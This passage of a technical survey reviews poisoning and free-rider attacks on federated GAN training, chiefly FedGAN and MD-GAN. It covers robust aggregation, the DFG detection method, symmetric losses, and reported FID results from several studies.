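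To monitor individual classes, FID per class and classifier agreement each need only one score per label, which is 62 scores for FEMNIST, and the defender does not have to know the source class. Shah and Ghosh argue that such monitoring is impractical because a defender would have to check every ordered pair of source and target classes, which is 3,782 pairs for FEMNIST. Obtaining correctly labelled images that no attacker could have altered is probably harder than computing the 62 scores.

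### Would a robust aggregator notice?

No published experiment appears to have tested this on a conditional GAN. If honest clients' data were alike, the eight honest updates in the example would be similar, and a median or MultiKrum might well suppress the two malicious ones. If the data differed, the malicious clients, which have no images labelled A, could pass for honest hospitals that never see class A.

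Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AntiFLipper* that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, which clipping would leave unchanged. In a conditional GAN, much of the difference from an honest update would probably be in the parameters specific to the target label, such as e(y). These parameters are a small part of the update, so a rule that measures distances between whole updates could miss the difference.

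Rahman and colleagues tested several defences on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 8 of 20 clients swapping the labels of paired classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Aggregation | Similar data | Moderately different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.1 | 44.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 62.9 | 57.9 |
| MultiKrum | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3 | 72.0 |

When clients' data differed moderately, MultiKrum missed a quarter of the attackers and excluded a third of the honest clients. AntiFLipper did better by using two checks. Each client reports how accurately the shared model predicts its labels, which AntiFLipper adjusts for the client's mix of classes, and AntiFLipper also checks the direction of changes to the final layer. But when clients' data differed greatly and attackers falsified their reports, AntiFLipper caught only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs.

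Plain averaging can work better than robust aggregation when clients' data differ greatly. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained classifiers with one poisoned client among ten. When each client held a single class, averaging beat every robust rule they tested. When clients had similar data, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules on the simplest model.

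Their explanation is that false labels can move a gradient only a limited distance. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and δ the malicious share. If poisoned gradients lie no farther away than about ξ, averaging leaves an error of order δ²ξ², and no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee a smaller order. For the trimmed mean, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², ignoring constants, which is 2.8 at a malicious share of 20% and 25 at 40%. The theory covers models that minimise one loss, so it is only suggestive for GANs. Averaging also does not remove the attack, and in the ten-client example it lets the full 1/6 through.

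A server that receives clients' generators could test the images they produce instead of their parameters. When the server requests a B, the generator from an honest hospital with no class A images should still produce one. A malicious client's generator would produce an A half the time, or five times in six with repetition, if it had fully learned that client's data. Only part of this difference would appear after one round of local training, and the server would need a trustworthy classifier to detect it. Shah and Ghosh suggest checks of this general kind as future work.

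Another approach changes the training to reduce the harm from false labels. Thekumparampil and colleagues randomly relabel the generated images at the same error rates as the real data before passing them to the discriminator. In the ten-client example, they would relabel a fifth of the generated A images as B. The generator could then match the poisoned data only by producing images of the requested class. On MNIST with half the labels wrong, 99.4% of the generated digits matched the request. But this method and a similar one by Kaneko and colleagues require known or estimated error rates, and malicious clients can change their error rates every round.

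## What happens when clients send only discriminator feedback?

In FedGAN, the server receives each client's generator and can at least produce images with it. In MD-GAN, clients have no generator and send only feedback on the server's images. The server uses that feedback directly in its next generator update. Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola (2018), who introduced MD-GAN, warned that clients could make their discriminators "lie to the server's generator", and left the problem to future work. Later experiments have mostly concerned clients that contribute nothing, a milder problem than deliberate attack.

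### One round of MD-GAN

At the start of each round, the server's generator produces k batches of images and sends every client two of them. The client trains its discriminator on one batch and its own real images, then computes its feedback, the pixel gradients, on the other batch. The server combines all the clients' feedback into one gradient for the generator's parameters and takes one Adam step.

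Periodically, each client also passes its discriminator to another client chosen at random, so that no discriminator overfits one client's data. In tests with similar data on every client, Hardy and colleagues found that MD-GAN scored better on CIFAR-10 than averaging both the generator and the discriminator across clients, and about the same on MNIST with convolutional networks.

A malicious client without a copy of the generator knows less about it but can still do much to manipulate its training. The server updates the generator against the gradient it receives, so a large negative value for a pixel pushes the generator to brighten that pixel. A client that sent such values for the same corner of every image could probably teach the generator to draw a white square there, without corrupting any data. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of the feedback, so one client's enormous values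 could still outweigh everyone else's, even though Adam would keep the update to a normal size.

### Where a robust aggregator could go

Taking the median of pixel gradients makes sense only if the clients judge the same images. They do when the server generates a single batch (k = 1). When it generates as many batches as there are clients, each client judges a different batch, so the server can't compare their gradients pixel by pixel. Hardy and colleagues got better results with several batches than with one, so using a single batch to make feedback comparable may lower image quality.

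Intermediate values of k create small groups. With ten clients and three batches, the groups have four, three and three members. If two clients are malicious and the server assigns batches at random, both land in the same group in about 27% of rounds. They then make up at least half of that group, so taking a median within it doesn't guarantee robustness.

The server could instead convert each client's feedback into a generator gradient and apply the robust rule to the gradients. This works for any k, but it takes a separate backward pass through the generator for every client. It can also give a different result from applying the rule to the feedback directly. Suppose three honest clients judge the same image and return (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for two pixels. The pixel-by-pixel median is (0, 0), so the generator gets no update from this image. If one generator parameter changes both pixels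 equally, the three clients' gradients for that parameter are 1, 1 and 0, and their median is 1. Averaging gives 2/3 in either order. A median over pixels could therefore discard useful feedback when honest discriminators react to different flaws.

No published study appears to have tested a median, a trimmed mean or Krum on discriminator feedback. The GAN experiment by Tupitsa and colleagues applied a geometric median to the clients' optimiser steps, not to discriminator feedback.

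Some rules for combining discriminators would make an attack easier. *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data* proposes that, when clients have different data, discriminators that accept an image should get more weight, because a client without a rare class will wrongly reject images of that class. The weight is proportional to $e^{\lambda D}$, where D is the discriminator's output. If nine clients output 0.1 and a malicious one outputs 1, the plain average is 0.19, but with λ = 5 the weighted average is 0.92. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes rules that range from the average to the strictest discriminator. Those would instead favour a client that falsely reported near-perfect separation of real and generated images.

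Methods designed for privacy may offer more protection. *G-PATE* (2019) combines gradients from many discriminators under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. *DataLens* (2021) keeps only the largest entries of each discriminator's gradient and replaces them with their signs, so one client can change the sum for any entry by at most 2. This should weaken attacks that rely on large gradients, though several attackers could still decide the result where honest clients disagree.

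### Clients that have no data

A free-rider wants the finished generator but has no real data to contribute. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) describes free-riders in ordinary federated learning that hide this by sending back the difference between the last two shared models, sometimes with added noise. MD-GAN clients never receive the generator's parameters during training, so a free-rider there has to make up its feedback some other way.

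Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments on this in *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN*. Five honest clients each held 5,000 images, spread evenly over the classes, and up to five free-riders joined them. The free-riders gave their discriminators random weights and never trained them. Everyone else trained with WGAN-GP for 100 rounds, and each result is the average of three runs. The table gives FID for MD-GAN with and without discriminator swapping, and for a defence called DFG.

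| Data set and version | No free-riders | Five free-riders | Five free-riders, with DFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no swapping | 76.98 | 99.67 | not reported |
| MNIST, swapping | 74.05 | 104.43 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, no swapping | 78.59 | 95.67 | 85.96 |
| CIFAR-10, swapping | 78.36 | 101.98 | 86.01 |
| CIFAR-100, no swapping | 80.45 | 96.07 | 88.21 |
| CIFAR-100, swapping | 79.40 | 101.37 | 90.31 |

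FID rose with every free-rider added. Swapping discriminators made the damage worse, because an honest client that swapped with a free-rider got a random discriminator in place of its trained one.

The published version, *Defending Against Free-Riders Attacks in Distributed Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), adds two kinds of free-rider. One trains its discriminator with the server's images as real and random pixels as fake. The other downloads a discriminator already trained on CIFAR-100. The next table gives FID on CIFAR-10 without swapping. "DFG" here is the variant that uses an isolation forest, the outlier detector that FedDetect also uses.

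| Free-riders (with five honest clients) | Untrained, no defence | Untrained, DFG | Trained on generated images, no defence | Trained on generated images, DFG | Pretrained, no defence | Pretrained, DFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 146.5 | 80.5 | 144.1 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| 2 | 390.9 | 92.6 | 299.8 | 106.8 | 107.1 | 98.3 |
| 3 | 439.0 | 116.0 | 391.9 | 117.2 | 120.1 | 108.7 |
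| 5 | 454.1 | 128.7 | 449.8 | 129.2 | 174.3 | 139.6 |
| 10 | 470.8 | 140.2 | 470.1 | 135.6 | 475.9 | 143.8 |

Two untrained discriminators out of seven were enough to ruin the generator. An untrained discriminator is a fixed function, so its feedback can push the generator the same way every round, much like the constant error in the small games. Feedback that was fresh noise in each round would only slow training down. Pretrained discriminators did far less harm in small numbers, since they had learned something about photographs.

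The size of the effect differs greatly between the two versions of the study. With five untrained free-riders on CIFAR-10, FID was 95.67 in the 2022 version and 454.1 in the published one. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from a change in how free-riders drew their random weights. In 2022, they used the same method as honest clients, while in the later experiments each picked one of four methods. Some of these could produce much larger weights in the discriminator's last layer, and therefore much larger feedback. WGAN-GP's penalty on steep discriminators would not prevent this, because it is applied during training and free-riders never train. If larger feedback explains the difference, clipping each client's feedback might prevent most of the damage.

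### How DFG finds free-riders

Every ten rounds, the server sends all clients the same 500 generated images, and each client returns a list of its discriminator's scores for them. The server also scores the images with a random, untrained discriminator, as an example of how a free-rider would respond. It then sorts all the lists, including its own, into two clusters by distance. In the 2022 version, the server assumes that every client whose list is in the same cluster as its own is a free-rider, and ignores that client's feedback.

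The published version adds a second reference, a discriminator that the server trains on real data. The server classifies clients in that discriminator's cluster as honest. If the untrained reference is alone in its cluster, the server classifies no clients as free-riders. The server can also replace clustering with the isolation forest.

DFG+, an extended version in the 2022 paper, protects swapping. The server tells each client how far its scores were from everyone else's, and honest clients refuse to swap with any client in the more distant group.

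Without the untrained reference, the server has two clusters and must guess which one is honest. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with five free-riders on CIFAR-10. About 21% of the clients the server excluded were free-riders, and it caught only 11% of the free-riders. With the reference, both figures were 100% in every test.

Detection was less accurate in the published experiments, where free-riders were more varied. On CIFAR-10, the isolation forest made no mistakes when there were up to three untrained free-riders. With five, it caught 62% of them, and 85% of the clients it excluded were free-riders. With ten, it caught 45%.

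FID stayed surprisingly low even when DFG missed some free-riders. With five free-riders, DFG caught 62% of them, leaving about two, and FID was 128.7. Two free-riders without a defence had raised it to 390.9. The isolation forest may have caught the most extreme free-riders, which did most of the harm, or it may have missed free-riders mainly in early probes and caught them later. With three free-riders, detection was perfect, yet FID was 116.0 instead of about 80, probably because the remaining ninety rounds did not repair the damage from the ten rounds before the first probe.

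Removing clients, on the other hand, may do little harm when their data are alike. Hardy and colleagues started with ten clients and crashed one at regular intervals until none were left. On MNIST this barely affected the results. On CIFAR-10 quality fell from the first crash onwards, but it remained comparable to that of a GAN trained on one machine until eight clients had crashed.

### When DFG fails

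When clients swapped discriminators and ten clients were free-riders, DFG lowered FID on CIFAR-10 only from 477.5 to 427.7. Free-riders could get a trained discriminator from an honest client and then respond to probes as an honest client would. More than half of clients' decisions to refuse or allow a swap were wrong.

DFG also made results slightly worse when a minority of free-riders used a discriminator pretrained on CIFAR-100, the dataset the honest clients were training on. With three of these free-riders, FID was 118.9 without a defence, 125.3 with the isolation forest and 131.0 with clustering. The free-riders all had the same discriminator, so their scores agreed closely, while the honest clients' scores varied and some looked like outliers. A group of attackers could exploit this by coordinating their answers.

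All the honest clients in these experiments had the same mix of classes. A hospital with unusual patients would train a discriminator that scored the probe images differently, and DFG might exclude it. The published version also gives the server 5,000 real images, as many as any honest client has, which a federation of hospitals might not be able to provide.

### Could DFG stop a deliberate attacker?

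The probes expose a free-rider because it does not know what real images look like. An attacker with real data could train an honest discriminator, use it to answer the probes, and send harmful feedback in ordinary rounds. It could easily tell which is which, because the server asks for scores in a probe and pixel gradients in an ordinary round.

Even a client that used one discriminator for both scores and gradients could pass. The corners of MNIST images are black, with a brightness of 0. Suppose a client adds ten times the brightness of one corner pixel to its honest score. Its score for any image with a black corner stays the same, but its gradient with respect to that pixel changes by 10. The manipulation would begin to show in the scores only after the generator had started to brighten the corner. A brightness of 0.1, for instance, would shift the score by 1.

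DFG might do better against the client with marked images in Jin and Li's experiment. That client's discriminator learns to reject anything without the patch, so its scores for generated images would probably stand out. But DFG has the same weakness as their loss-based detection, because it relies on clients to report honestly about their own discriminators.

MD-GAN allows one check that needs no real data. The feedback depends only on the discriminator and the server's images, so anyone who has both can recompute it. In the version with swapping, clients already send each other their discriminators, so the receiving client could recompute the sender's last feedback and report a mismatch. This would expose a client that sent false gradients, but not one that trained its discriminator on corrupted data, and a malicious receiver could make false accusations. Nobody appears to have tried this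 check. *Generating Synthetic Data in a Secure Federated General Adversarial Networks* (2022) considers the related problem of whether clients trained their discriminators on the images the server sent, and treats the uncertainty as an opportunity for poisoning.

Zhao and colleagues list malicious clients as future work in the published version, and no defence of MD-GAN against them seems to have appeared since.

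### Feedback that is sometimes false

The closest theory concerns an ordinary GAN with one discriminator. Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018), in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, let the discriminator train honestly but alter its output on the way to the generator. In their simplest case, the generator receives 1 − D instead of D with probability p. With the original GAN loss and an ideal discriminator, the generator then minimises

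$$2\,JSD - \log 4 - p\left[KL(p_{data}\|p_g) + KL(p_g\|p_{data})\right]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) cannot exceed log 2, but the KL divergences have no upper limit. So no matter how small p is, the generator can lower its loss without limit by moving away from the real data, for example by collapsing to a few images.

If ten MD-GAN clients had identical discriminators and one always reversed its output, plain averaging would give the same objective with p = 0.1. When D is 0.01, as it might be early in training, the reversing client's gradient is 99 times as large as an honest client's, so it outweighs the other nine combined.

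Xu and colleagues avoid this with a symmetric loss, which only changes sign when D is reversed. The simplest version replaces log(1 − D) with 0.5 − D. If a tenth of the feedback is reversed, the expected loss is 0.8 times the honest one, so the generator still improves, but more slowly. They prove that if both networks use symmetric losses and more than half of the feedback is honest, the best generator matches the real data however the discriminator's output is altered. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator, which under these losses outputs only 0 or 1 wherever the real and generated distributions differ. Such outputs give the generator almost no gradient, so the theorem doesn't show that training would find the best generator.

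In experiments, the symmetric losses worked well with ordinary discriminators. A GAN with a symmetric loss learned all eight clusters of a simple two-dimensional data set even when 40% of the feedback was reversed, while the standard GAN did not. The MNIST experiments falsified 30% of the feedback in one of three ways. Without limits on the discriminator's weights, the standard GAN collapsed, but the symmetric one still generated good digits. Tight limits helped the standard GAN somewhat.

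This theory assumes that a client only alters the discriminator's output, which can scale or reverse the honest gradient for an image but cannot otherwise change its direction. An MD-GAN client sends pixel gradients, so it can choose any direction. The free-rider experiments suggest that this difference matters. WGAN-GP has a linear loss closely related to the symmetric ones, yet two untrained discriminators among seven still ruined the generator.
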